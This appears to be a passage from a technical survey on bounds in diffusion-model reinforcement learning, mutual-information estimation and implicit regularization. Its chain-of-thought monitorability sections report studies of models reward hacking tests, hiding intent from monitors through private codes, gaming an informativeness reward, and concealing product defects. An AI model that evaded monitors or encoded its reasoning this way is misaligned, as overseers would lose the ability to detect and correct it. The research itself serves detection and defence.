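The CUBO of the preceding section is the case β = 2. Computing this bound exactly would again require every order, so SPG uses a version that works one token at a time. For AA it is

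$$\frac1\beta\left[\log\frac{a^\beta+b^\beta}{2}+\log\frac{c^\beta+d^\beta}{2}\right].$$

Wang and colleagues use this two-token case to show how the slopes of the two bounds differ. The slope of the ELBO is 1/(2a) with respect to a and 1/(2b) with respect to b, so it is steeper for the smaller probability. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the ELBO is three times as steep in b as in a, while the upper bound at β = 2 is three times as steep in a as in b. The ELBO goes to minus infinity when b reaches zero, even though the model can still write AA by revealing the second token first.

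The logged value is not a proven upper bound, because the program drops a constant that the theorem behind SPG adds. The constant doesn't depend on the parameters, so it has no gradient. With a = d = 0.9 and b = c = 0.1, the true log-likelihood is log 0.41, or −0.892, but the logged "upper bound" at β = 1 is lower, at −1.386. The constant is zero only if β is at least the number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues used values of at most 2 for outputs of 256 tokens. When the logged value falls, the proven upper bound also falls, but it may still be far above the log-likelihood. The estimate is also too low on average, because they took the logarithm of an average over only two masked versions of each text.

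Because the upper bound is hard to estimate, the best version of SPG uses an equal mixture of the two bounds for bad outputs. At 256 tokens, it was more accurate than the best earlier method on four benchmarks: 86.1% against 82.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 40.0% against 37.4% on MATH500 (harder mathematics problems), 70.7% against 52.3% on Countdown, and 94.0% against 67.0% on 4-by-4 Sudoku.

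Much of this gain comes from causes other than the mixture. When SPG used the ELBO alone for bad outputs, with everything else unchanged, average accuracy was only 1.0 to 7.6 points lower than with the mixture. On Countdown the difference was 2.8 points, while replacing SPG's masking scheme with plain random masking lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

### Keeping the gap closed during training

SPG leaves the gap free to grow. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, try to keep it small, starting from the identity

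$$\nabla\,\mathrm{ELBO}=\nabla\log\pi-\nabla G.$$

The gap G is never negative, so wherever it is zero it is at a minimum and its gradient is also zero. The ELBO therefore gives exactly the right gradient when the bound is tight. As G grows, part of each update changes the gap instead of the likelihood. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the gap is smooth and the advantages are bounded, the error in the average gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the average gap. This would explain why ELBO-based training often starts well and becomes unstable later.

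One remedy is self-distillation. The program samples outputs from the current model and trains the model to raise their evidence lower bound (ELBO), regardless of their reward. If the optimization is perfect and the network is flexible enough, the model keeps the same distribution over outputs, and the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood closes. In practice, the program adds the ELBO gradient, multiplied by a small coefficient (usually 0.05), to every update.

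If the ELBO is used for both good and bad outputs and clipping is ignored, this is the same as adding 0.05 to every advantage. Such a shift would have no effect on average with exact likelihoods, because ∇log π averages to zero over a model's own outputs, but with the ELBO it tends to narrow the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood. The reward shift that failed in the SPG experiments was a much larger change of the same kind, which may be why the size of the coefficient matters so much. On Countdown, accuracy was 55.5% with a coefficient of 0.03, 80.1% with 0.05 and 52.7% with 0.07.

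Jiang and colleagues measured the gap directly only in the two-token model, where they could compute it exactly. The gap started at zero and grew substantially over 1,500 steps with FPO, which simply substitutes the ELBO for the log-likelihood. It grew less with SPG, and adding DiPOD to either method limited the gap.

On LLaDA-8B-Instruct with outputs of 256 tokens, DiPOD raised FPO's accuracy on Countdown from 12.5% to 75.4%. Its gains over SPG on the two mathematics sets were small, 0.7 and 2.2 points. On the puzzles the result depends heavily on the output length:

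| Accuracy (%) | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, SPG | 68.8 | 52.0 | 70.3 |
| Countdown, SPG with DiPOD | 44.5 | 80.1 | 55.5 |
| Sudoku, SPG | 44.4 | 25.1 | 40.6 |
| Sudoku, SPG with DiPOD | 25.0 | 97.6 | 36.4 |

DiPOD scores much higher at 256 tokens and lower at the other lengths. Jiang and colleagues report that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and that Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%. They also report 52.0% for SPG on Countdown, well below the 70.7% that Wang and colleagues reported. There is good evidence that DiPOD closes the gap in a small model, but single runs like these can't establish how much closing it improves a large model.

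### The model that trains and the model that writes

Even a perfectly tight ELBO would not match how text is generated, because it treats every order of revealing tokens as equally likely and the program that generates text does not. In the SPG experiments, the program worked through the output in blocks of 32 tokens and at each step revealed the two about which the model was most confident. In the example where the two orders give AA probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, a decoder that always reveals the left token first would write AA with probability 0.1, although the likelihood under random orders is 0.2. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *training-inference mismatch* for both this difference and the gap between the bound and the likelihood. Weights built from ELBOs cannot correct for the difference in orders, because the outputs do not come from the distribution that the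 ELBO describes. SPG's masking scheme reduces it by masking texts block by block, which produces partly masked texts much like those the decoder works on.

GDSD, for guided denoiser self-distillation, avoids likelihoods of whole texts. It starts from the known best policy under a KL penalty, here the old policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(ψA), where A is the advantage and ψ sets the strength, and then rescaled. Tang and colleagues derive from this what the network should predict at each masked version x_t of a text x₀. Leaving out a second term that holds the model near a reference, they minimize

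$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0|x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_0|x_t)}-\psi A(x_0)\right)^2.$$

Here p(x₀|x_t) is the product of the network's probabilities for the hidden tokens. This product is easy to compute but the rescaling constant is not, so GDSD either ignores the constant or removes it by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position. Other methods estimate the ELBO from the same probabilities, but GDSD never treats the sum of their logs as the log-likelihood of the text.

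The method is also approximate because the network predicts the hidden tokens independently of one another, while the reward usually depends on how they combine. If only AB and BA earn a reward, a network that can produce both by choosing each token independently will also sometimes produce AA and BB, so it cannot match its target exactly.

In tests on Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, average Sudoku accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 71.8% for ESPO, the best ELBO-based method tested. On Countdown it was 83.5%, compared with 66.8%. The gains on LLaDA-8B were smaller, at 0.6 to 5 points over the best earlier method on most tasks. Subtracting the average log-probability helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Baselines in this field are also unstable. In these tests, SPG scored 88.2% on Sudoku at 256 tokens without worked examples in the prompt, where Jiang and colleagues had reported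 25.1%.

### Evidence in favour of the ELBO

The alternative to a bound is often worse. A *trajectory-based* estimate records the steps by which the model produced an output and adds up their log-probabilities. It follows the actual decoder, but calculating a gradient through every step takes much more computation. When Wang and colleagues tried a method of this kind on LLaDA-8B, each update on MATH500 took 7.5 minutes instead of 0.6, and average accuracy on Countdown was 46.1%, compared with 69.9% for SPG.

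In the fullest comparison, *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several training objectives, likelihood estimates and samplers. The choice of objective made little difference. With an ELBO-based estimate, the model reached 0.95 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for, about 4.7 times faster than with FlowGRPO, a trajectory-based method.

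Most of that speedup comes from the sampler. A trajectory-based estimate needs random sampling steps, because a deterministic step has no useful probability. The ELBO needs only the finished image, so it works with a deterministic sampler that takes about 10 steps instead of 40. When both methods used random sampling, the ELBO method was only 1.24 times faster.

Choi and colleagues also found that four of their six ELBO estimators trained stably. The other two weighted the noise levels by (1 − t)/t, the weighting that makes the loss a true bound on the image's log-likelihood, up to a constant. The four stable estimators used other weightings. The result therefore supports the ELBO as a practical training signal, but it is poor evidence that the signal works by tracking the likelihood closely. They leave diffusion language models to future work.

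Developers of large language models also substitute the ELBO for the likelihood in reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues list LLaDA2.1 as an example, and the previous version of that model reached 100 billion parameters. This suggests that the bias is tolerable in at least some large runs, but it doesn't show how large the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood became.

### What to log

Reward and gradient size are worth plotting, and Wang and colleagues found smaller and steadier gradients with the mixture of bounds than with either bound alone. But reward and gradient size can both look normal while the gap between the bound and the true likelihood grows. Plotting the average ratio of new to old probability as well takes little extra work. Over the old policy's outputs, true ratios average one, but ELBO ratios need not. A lasting departure from one is a reason to investigate, but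 it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a changing gap, the decoder or noisy estimates.

For masked models, a trainer can check the gap more directly, because it is zero exactly when every order gives a text the same probability. Every few hundred steps, the trainer can take a few dozen outputs, draw perhaps 16 random orders for each, and compute the text's log-probability under each order, one token at a time. The average of these log-probabilities estimates the ELBO. The logarithm of the average probability is the importance-weighted bound from the preceding section, and the difference between the two is, on average, no larger than the gap. If the difference grows, the gap has become at least that large. A small difference is weaker evidence, since 16 orders may miss the few that contribute most to the text's probability.

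The program should plot discouraged outputs separately, because an update can lower their bound just by widening its gap from the likelihood. It should score the same bad outputs with the same orders before and after an update. In the earlier example, where the orders went from 0.18 each to 0.1 and 0.3, the average logarithm fell by 0.038 while the logarithm of the average rose by 0.105. If that pattern appears across many outputs, training is loosening the bound rather than making the bad outputs rarer.

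Diffusion models for images or robot control have no token orders to compare, but they can be tested with self-distillation. The trainer freezes the current model, trains a copy on its outputs by raising their ELBO, and compares the two models' average ELBO on fresh outputs from the frozen model. A proof by Jiang and colleagues implies that no model's average ELBO on those outputs can exceed the frozen model's average log-likelihood. The gap between the frozen model's average log-likelihood and its average ELBO is therefore at least as large as the copy's improvement, apart from sampling error.

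## Training for mutual information and for readable reasoning

The ELBO is at least a lower bound on the log-likelihood. When trainers maximize mutual information, the value they log may not bound the target in either direction, because it can be a lower bound on a quantity that is itself an upper bound on the target. Researchers have long used this kind of training to learn image features. In 2026 they applied it to the reasoning that language models write before they answer, to keep that reasoning useful for spotting misbehaviour.

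### From mutual information to InfoNCE

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\,|\,x)}{p(y)}\right].$$

Mutual information equals the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero when neither variable helps to predict the other. Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly half the time and otherwise writes a program that tricks the tests. If its reasoning always indicates correctly which it will do, the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer is log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the indication is right nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

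The hard part is p(y), which averages p(y|x) over every possible x. *InfoNCE*, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an average over a sample instead. The program draws K independent pairs and computes

$$\hat I=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_j,y_i)}}.$$

The *critic* f scores how well x and y fit together. It is usually a neural network, but its ideal value is log p(y|x), so a program that can compute this probability doesn't need a network. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) first proved, in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, that the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true mutual information.

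The estimate also cannot exceed log K. The score in the numerator is one of the K terms in the sum below it, so the fraction is at most K. InfoNCE equals log K minus the loss of a classifier that picks the right x for each y from K candidates. Once this loss reaches zero, the estimate stays at log K even if x and y share more information.

With 16 pairs, the estimate cannot exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. Reasoning that always reveals whether the program is honest would give an average estimate of 0.66 nats, slightly below the true 0.693. But if a model chose among 22,000 equally likely answers and its reasoning always identified the right one, the true value would be 10 nats and the estimate would be 2.77.

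Poole and colleagues saw this levelling-off in tests on correlated Gaussians, where they knew the true mutual information. Another lower bound had no such limit, but its estimates were very noisy when the mutual information was large. None of the methods they tried was both accurate and steady when the mutual information was large and the batches were small.

If p(y|x) can be computed, leaving x_i out of its own average turns the same formula into an upper bound. For the reasoning that is right nine times in ten, with 16 pairs, the lower bound averages 0.35 and the upper bound 0.39, while the true value is 0.368. The upper bound is much less reliable in small batches, and it becomes infinite if none of the other candidates could have produced y.

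### How much information N samples can certify

A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow only slowly with the number of samples, whatever formula is used. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a number from N independent pairs and guarantees, for every distribution the pairs could come from, that the number is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. They prove that if N is at least 50, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 with a probability of at least 96%.

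They prove a stricter limit, ln N, for lower bounds on the KL divergence from p to q when someone knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. If such a bound is valid with probability 1 − δ for every p and q, it is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The proof replaces q with a contaminated distribution that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Every point then has at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence from p to the contaminated distribution is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, all N samples from the contaminated distribution are drawn from q. A bound that rarely exceeds the true divergence for the contaminated distribution can therefore rarely exceed ln N for q.

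Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the stricter limit applies to someone who knows the joint distribution but can only sample the two variables separately. Someone training a language model is in a similar position, because they can compute the probability of a piece of reasoning followed by an answer, but not the total probability of the answer.

Under the ln N limit, certifying 10 nats takes about 22,000 samples, and certifying 50 nats, the information in 72 coin flips, takes about 5 × 10²¹. The 2 ln N + 5 limit is weaker and would allow 50 nats from about six billion pairs, although the theorem doesn't imply that any procedure achieves this. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the ln N limit for the case where only samples from both distributions are available, and concludes that the number of samples required grows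 exponentially with the information.

These limits apply only to lower bounds that must hold for every distribution. If there is good reason to assume that two variables are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information can be calculated as −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. The limits also do not apply to estimates without guarantees. McAllester and Stratos propose using the difference between two entropy estimates. Each entropy estimate has an upper-bound guarantee, but the difference is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the mutual information. It outperformed existing lower bounds on synthetic data.

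Training may be able to increase mutual information even if nobody can certify how much there is. Poole and colleagues suggest that its gradient may be easier to estimate than its value, since unknown constants such as the entropy of the data drop out of the gradient.

### Tighter bounds with worse features

More information, or a better estimate of it, does not necessarily make a model more useful. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves. They trained two networks to turn the halves into features with as much estimated mutual information as possible, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from the top half's features. A linear classifier given raw pixels instead is right about 85% of the time.

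In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used invertible encoders, which preserve all information, so the true mutual information stayed constant during training. The estimate and the classifier's accuracy still rose. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make the digits hard to classify. Accuracy fell well below that of a classifier using raw pixels, although the true mutual information again did not change.

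They also compared critics on a lower bound without the log K limit. A more flexible critic gave a tighter bound than two simpler ones, but its features were barely better than raw pixels, while the simpler critics' features were clearly better. The difference in tightness could not have shown up with InfoNCE, because with batches of 128 all the critics were close to its maximum of 4.85 nats.

In another comparison, Tschannen and colleagues trained convolutional and plain networks to the same value of the bound. The convolutional networks produced clearly better features, although both kinds reach about 94% accuracy when trained on labelled digits. The researchers conclude that the success of these methods depends heavily on the network design and the form of the estimator, and only loosely on mutual information. These are small experiments on one easy data set, but they are enough to refute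 the idea that a higher estimate means better features.

They also found that the estimate can exceed the true mutual information when the K pairs are not independent, as when a batch contains several patches of the same image. The estimate is then no longer a lower bound.

### What the estimate says about a chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to trick the tests. Trainers want reasoning from which the monitor can predict misbehaviour. They could reward the model whenever a monitor's prediction is correct, but that requires labelled examples, and nobody can list in advance every kind of misbehaviour worth detecting. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues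 (2026) therefore maximize how much information the reasoning carries about the whole answer.

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the answer, and Y the property that the monitor should predict. If Y depends only on the prompt and the answer, then

$$I(O;Z\,|\,X)=I(Y;Z\,|\,X)+I(O;Z\,|\,Y,X).$$

The left side is the proxy, the information about the whole answer. The first term on the right is the information about the property. Anwar and colleagues prove that if this term is zero, reading the reasoning cannot help even an ideal monitor. For a property that is present half the time, their results imply that a monitor needs at least 0.08 nats for 70% accuracy, 0.37 for 90% and 0.64 for 99%. The last term is the information about everything else in the answer, and it is never negative, so the proxy is an upper bound on the information about the property.

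To estimate the proxy, the program generates 16 attempts at each prompt and computes the probability of each attempt's answer given the reasoning from each of the 16. This is InfoNCE with exact probabilities instead of a critic, so the estimate is on average a lower bound on the proxy and can't exceed ln 16, or about 2.77 nats.

Because of these two steps, the logged number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the target. Suppose one model's reasoning always shows whether its program will trick the tests but gives no other information about the program. The target is 0.693 nats and the average estimate is 0.66, so the estimate is not an upper bound. Suppose another model's reasoning gives no information about whether the program will trick the tests but shows which of eight equally likely layouts it will have. The target is zero and the average estimate is 1.83, so the estimate is not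 a lower bound either. Training on the estimate would favour the second model, even though its reasoning is useless for predicting whether the program will trick the tests.

Anwar and colleagues also divide the estimate by the answer's length in tokens, to avoid rewarding long answers. An estimate of 2 nats is therefore logged as 0.05 for a 40-token answer and 0.10 for a 20-token answer. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt scores zero, however candid its reasoning, so the estimate can rise because the answers have become more varied.

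They do prove that if training only adds content to the reasoning, and the information about the answer rises, then an ideal monitor gets no worse at predicting any property and better at predicting at least one. That property could be the layout. Real training can also delete content, though, and a real monitor may be unable to use information that an ideal one could.

### Adding the estimate to the reward

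Anwar and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen models with 7 billion parameters in three settings that made cheating possible. In programming, the reward depended on two visible tests, and a hidden third test exposed programs written only for those two. In mathematics, the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third setting, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned the reward for any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one. Another Qwen model served as the monitor.

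Training a model directly against a monitor can make the monitor uninformative, because the model may learn to get the monitor's approval without behaving any better. When the reward included that approval, the monitor's accuracy fell in all three settings. In mathematics and Lean, accuracy also dropped sharply when the model trained on the task reward alone, so keeping the monitor out of the reward was not enough to keep the reasoning informative.

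Adding the information estimate to the task and monitor rewards kept the monitor's accuracy high, though the result was less clear-cut in Lean. The model stopped cheating in programming, never started in mathematics, and cheated less in Lean. In programming and mathematics, the monitor's final accuracy was close to its accuracy in a comparison run that rewarded correct monitor predictions using the true labels. A separate language model graded how fully the reasoning accounted for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average grade was 2.60 with the estimate and 1.67 without it in programming, 2.47 and 0.97 in Lean, and almost the same in mathematics, at 3.33 and 3.27.

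The estimate was a poorer guide to the monitor's accuracy once it became part of the reward. Under the task and monitor rewards, the rank correlation between the estimate and accuracy during training was 0.93 in programming and 0.87 in mathematics. With the estimate in the reward, the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.04. Part of the fall may be harmless, because when accuracy stays high there is little variation for the estimate to track. But a team that trains on the estimate still needs to measure separately whether the monitor works.

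The estimate can also be high when the monitor cannot read the reasoning. It uses the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model can decipher counts as informative. Anwar and colleagues ran a stress test in which a smaller model solved simple equations and earned a reward when the monitor wrongly expected it to fail. Among five runs that also used the information reward, the highest estimate by far came from one whose reasoning the monitor could not follow. The model's accuracy on the equations collapsed in that run. The researchers suggest computing the estimate with another model's probabilities instead, but they did not test this.

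A simpler way to raise the estimate is to copy the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues looked for this in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, while training it on difficult science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt said that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55.1% did, and the estimate was 0.064 instead of 0.051. The researchers do not consider the difference in the estimates meaningful, and a judge model flagged only about 1% of cases as deliberate gaming. However, the estimate was about a quarter higher, and training lasted only 500 steps.

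### A constraint against private codes

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the estimate in a separate training stage, with no reward for the task or for the monitor's approval. Within each group of attempts, they treat all scores above the 75th percentile as equal, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also add a constraint that discourages *private codes*, in which ordinary phrases take on new meanings. For instance, "check the edge cases" might come to signal a program that tricks the tests.

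Limiting how much the overall mix of answers changes would not prevent this, because a model could keep the same mix while swapping the meanings of its reasoning. The constraint instead compares the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning with those that the original model would give after the same reasoning. It measures the difference by

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,z)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(o|x,z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o|x,z)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

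where π is the model in training and π_ref the original. Training aims to keep the average of this quantity within a budget. The program also applies the information gradient only to the reasoning and the constraint's gradient only to the answer.

Suppose that 10% of the programs the original model writes after a given piece of reasoning trick the tests. A private code that raised this to 90% would give a χ² of 7.1, far above the budget of 0.4 in the main programming experiment. If the increase were the same after every piece of reasoning, the budget would allow a rise to 29% at most. But the budget limits the average χ², so a code that caused the rise to 90% in only one case in twenty would add 0.36 to the average and stay within the budget.

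The constraint also preserves the original model's connection between reasoning and behaviour, even if that model already writes innocent-looking reasoning before it cheats. It doesn't limit which reasoning the trained model writes, so the model's behaviour can still change a great deal. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model has not become better at manipulating its reasoning to evade monitors.

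### Restoring reasoning that had become uninformative

For the programming experiment, Anwar and colleagues started from a model that had learned to cheat while evading the monitor. They used groups of eight attempts, so the estimate could not exceed 2.08 nats. These are the averages on held-out problems, with three training runs without the constraint and five with it:

| | Starting model | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
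|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor flags (recall) | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that it flags (false alarms) | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, the monitor's recall is higher but its precision is lower. Over all runs, only 132 of its 567 flags were correct (23%), compared with 369 of 477 (77%) with the constraint. The unconstrained models mostly made ordinary mistakes instead of cheating, and about two-thirds of their programs failed even the visible tests.

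Most of the improvement in safety came from the models cheating less often. Undetected cheating made up about 85% of the starting model's programs and about 17% of the constrained models' programs. If the monitor's recall had stayed at 1.4%, that 17% would have been 26%. The monitor still misses five cheating programs in eight, and its recall has a standard error of about seven percentage points. All the runs started from the same model, which the researchers chose because it cheated the most.

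Anwar and colleagues tested whether the constrained models had changed what their reasoning meant by having the starting model write programs from that reasoning. The starting model solved 47.6% of the tasks, while the constrained models solved 48.2% from the same reasoning. A widespread private code should have produced a larger difference, though an average could miss a rare one. In the reverse test, the constrained models solved only 10.8% of the tasks from the starting model's reasoning. That reasoning still led to bad programs, and the constrained models had learned to write different reasoning.

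In another experiment, training for brevity had made the reasoning less informative. After 200 steps with a length penalty, the average rating of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The information training recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

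An AI judge gave these ratings for how complete and legible the reasoning was, so they do not show that a monitor would catch more misbehaviour. They are also hard to reconcile with another comparison in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which lists a rating of 3.465 for the same training setting. That is below the starting point, whereas recovering 56.3% of the loss implies a rating of about 3.66. The two sets of ratings presumably come from different scoring conditions.

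More direct evidence comes from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers and to hide its intention to do so. Training with the constraint reduced the model's denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of questions about real defects. The monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, and its false alarm rate fell from 9.4% to 0.8%. Training without the constraint eliminated the denials.

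Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose chain of thought nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the final response would be safe. The training raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Neither monitor was used in the training, so the model could not have adapted to them. The researchers leave open whether the gains would persist under further training or pressure to evade a monitor.

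## Finding preferences that come from the optimizer and not the loss

Anwar and colleagues obtained informative reasoning by adding an estimate of its informativeness to the training objective. Training can also give a model a property that has no term in the objective. Suppose a model with two weights is trained to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1, 2), while from (3, 0) it reaches (3.4, 0.8). The loss is zero at both points, but the squared lengths of the weights are 5 and 12.2, so a trainer who wanted small weights could not tell from the loss which run had produced them.

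The gradient in this example always lies along the direction (1, 2), so gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point. When the starting point is zero, the nearest solution is also the smallest. Razin and Cohen (2020) recall in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that gradient-based training finds the smallest solution in linear regression generally. A preference that comes from the training procedure is called an *implicit regularizer*. It matters most in large networks, where many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data.

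### Early stopping and finite steps

Trainers often add an explicit penalty to the loss, such as ½λ times the squared length of the weights, to keep the weights small. Stopping early has a similar effect. Consider a single weight whose loss has curvature s (its second derivative) and a minimum at w*. After t steps of size η from zero, the weight has reached

$$w_t=\left[1-(1-\eta s)^t\right]w^*.$$

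Training to the end with the penalty would instead give w*·s/(s + λ). The two results agree if

$$\lambda=\frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1}.$$

After ten steps of size 0.1, a weight with curvature 1 is 65% of the way to its minimum, as if λ were 0.54, while a weight with curvature 0.1 is 10% of the way, as if λ were 0.95. An ordinary penalty has the same λ for every weight, so it only approximates early stopping. The implied penalty also fades as training continues. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) credit Ali and colleagues with the general formula, which covers all the weights of a linear regression at once.

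The size of the steps has an effect of its own. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with *gradient flow*, the smooth path that the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Let g be the gradient of the loss and H the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

$$-\eta g+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}Hg,$$

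plus smaller terms. A real step moves them by −ηg, without the second term. A flow can reproduce the real step only if its loss has an extra part that cancels this term. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so the loss that works is

$$\tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

Gradient descent therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, with a strength set by the step size. A quadratic loss shows how good the approximation is. If η times the curvature is 0.2, one gradient descent step multiplies the weight by 0.800. Over the same time, the corrected flow multiplies it by 0.803 and plain gradient flow by 0.819.

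The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not favor one zero-loss solution over another once training has reached one. It influences which solution training reaches by changing the path. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, while each gradient descent step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Small finite steps therefore bring the weights closer in size. The largest curvature at a solution is a² + b², which is lowest when the weights are equal in size, so the steps lead to a flatter minimum. Barrett and Dherin found the same bias towards flat minima in neural networks, and report that test errors were small there. They also showed that a trainer can add the penalty to the loss explicitly to control its strength directly.

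### Training at the edge of stability

The correction fails when the steps are large. If η times the curvature is 2.1, each real step multiplies the weight by −1.1, so the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. The corrected flow would multiply it by about 0.01, which predicts almost immediate convergence.

Neural networks often train close to this point. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) study the *sharpness*, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and measures the curvature in the most curved direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, the sharpness typically rises to this threshold during training, for reasons nobody has yet explained. The weights then oscillate along the most curved direction, and the loss goes up for a while. The run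 then recovers instead of diverging. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink, and the cycle starts again. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.

The recovery comes from a term that the usual analysis leaves out. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u its direction, x the current displacement and S the sharpness. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

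The middle term changes sign with x and averages out, but the last term remains because it contains x², which doesn't change sign. Every step down the loss therefore also reduces the sharpness slightly, and larger oscillations reduce it more.

The product model gives an extreme example. With η = 0.2, the threshold is 10. Gradient flow from a = 4 and b = 0.3 would end at a solution with sharpness 16. Gradient descent overshoots instead, and the error in ab grows from 0.2 to 5.7 in five steps. Gradient descent then settles at a solution with sharpness 2.3.

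Cohen and colleagues describe the path of the centre by a differential equation, which they call a *central flow*. When one direction is at the edge of stability, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

Here σ² is the variance of the oscillations. The researchers set it to the only value that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation becomes gradient flow. If several directions oscillate at once, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

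The researchers tested the equation on a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, and on several other architectures. The central flow stayed close to the weights that gradient descent reached, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations. The variance prediction is the most convincing evidence, because the researchers derived σ² from the sharpness alone, without fitting it to the oscillations. They also tested Barrett and Dherin's correction, which improved slightly on gradient flow below the threshold but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy between gradient flow and gradient descent arises.

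The derivation is informal, and the central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Large spikes in the loss and higher-order effects can also make it inaccurate. Both seem more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than with squared error. The theory covers only full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data. Researchers have seen similar dynamics with small batches, but Cohen and colleagues leave an equation for that case to future work.

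Under this theory, the loss along the central flow never rises, so a temporary rise in the logged loss need not mean that a training run is failing. Much of the logged loss may come from the oscillation, in which case the loss at the averaged weights is lower. The log does not include sharpness, so the trainer would have to compute it separately.

### A preference that no norm can describe

In the product model, the flattest solution also has the smallest weights. Researchers long hoped that every implicit regularizer would turn out to minimize some *norm*, meaning some measure of the size of the weights or of the function they compute. Razin and Cohen refuted this with a matrix of two rows and two columns. The training data fix three of its entries, and the task is to fill in the fourth:

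$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any value of x gives zero loss. The standard matrix norms are all smallest at x = 0, and every norm grows to infinity as x does. The model represents the matrix as a product of two or more matrices, starts with small random values, and trains by gradient flow.

The outcome depends on the determinant, which is the product of the entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. At zero loss the determinant is −1, whatever x is. But gradient flow on such a product of matrices cannot change the determinant's sign, which starts out positive half the time with common random starting values. In those runs, x times the lower-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. As training drives the lower-right entry towards zero and the other two towards one, x must grow without limit. By the time the loss is 0.0001, x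 is above 70.

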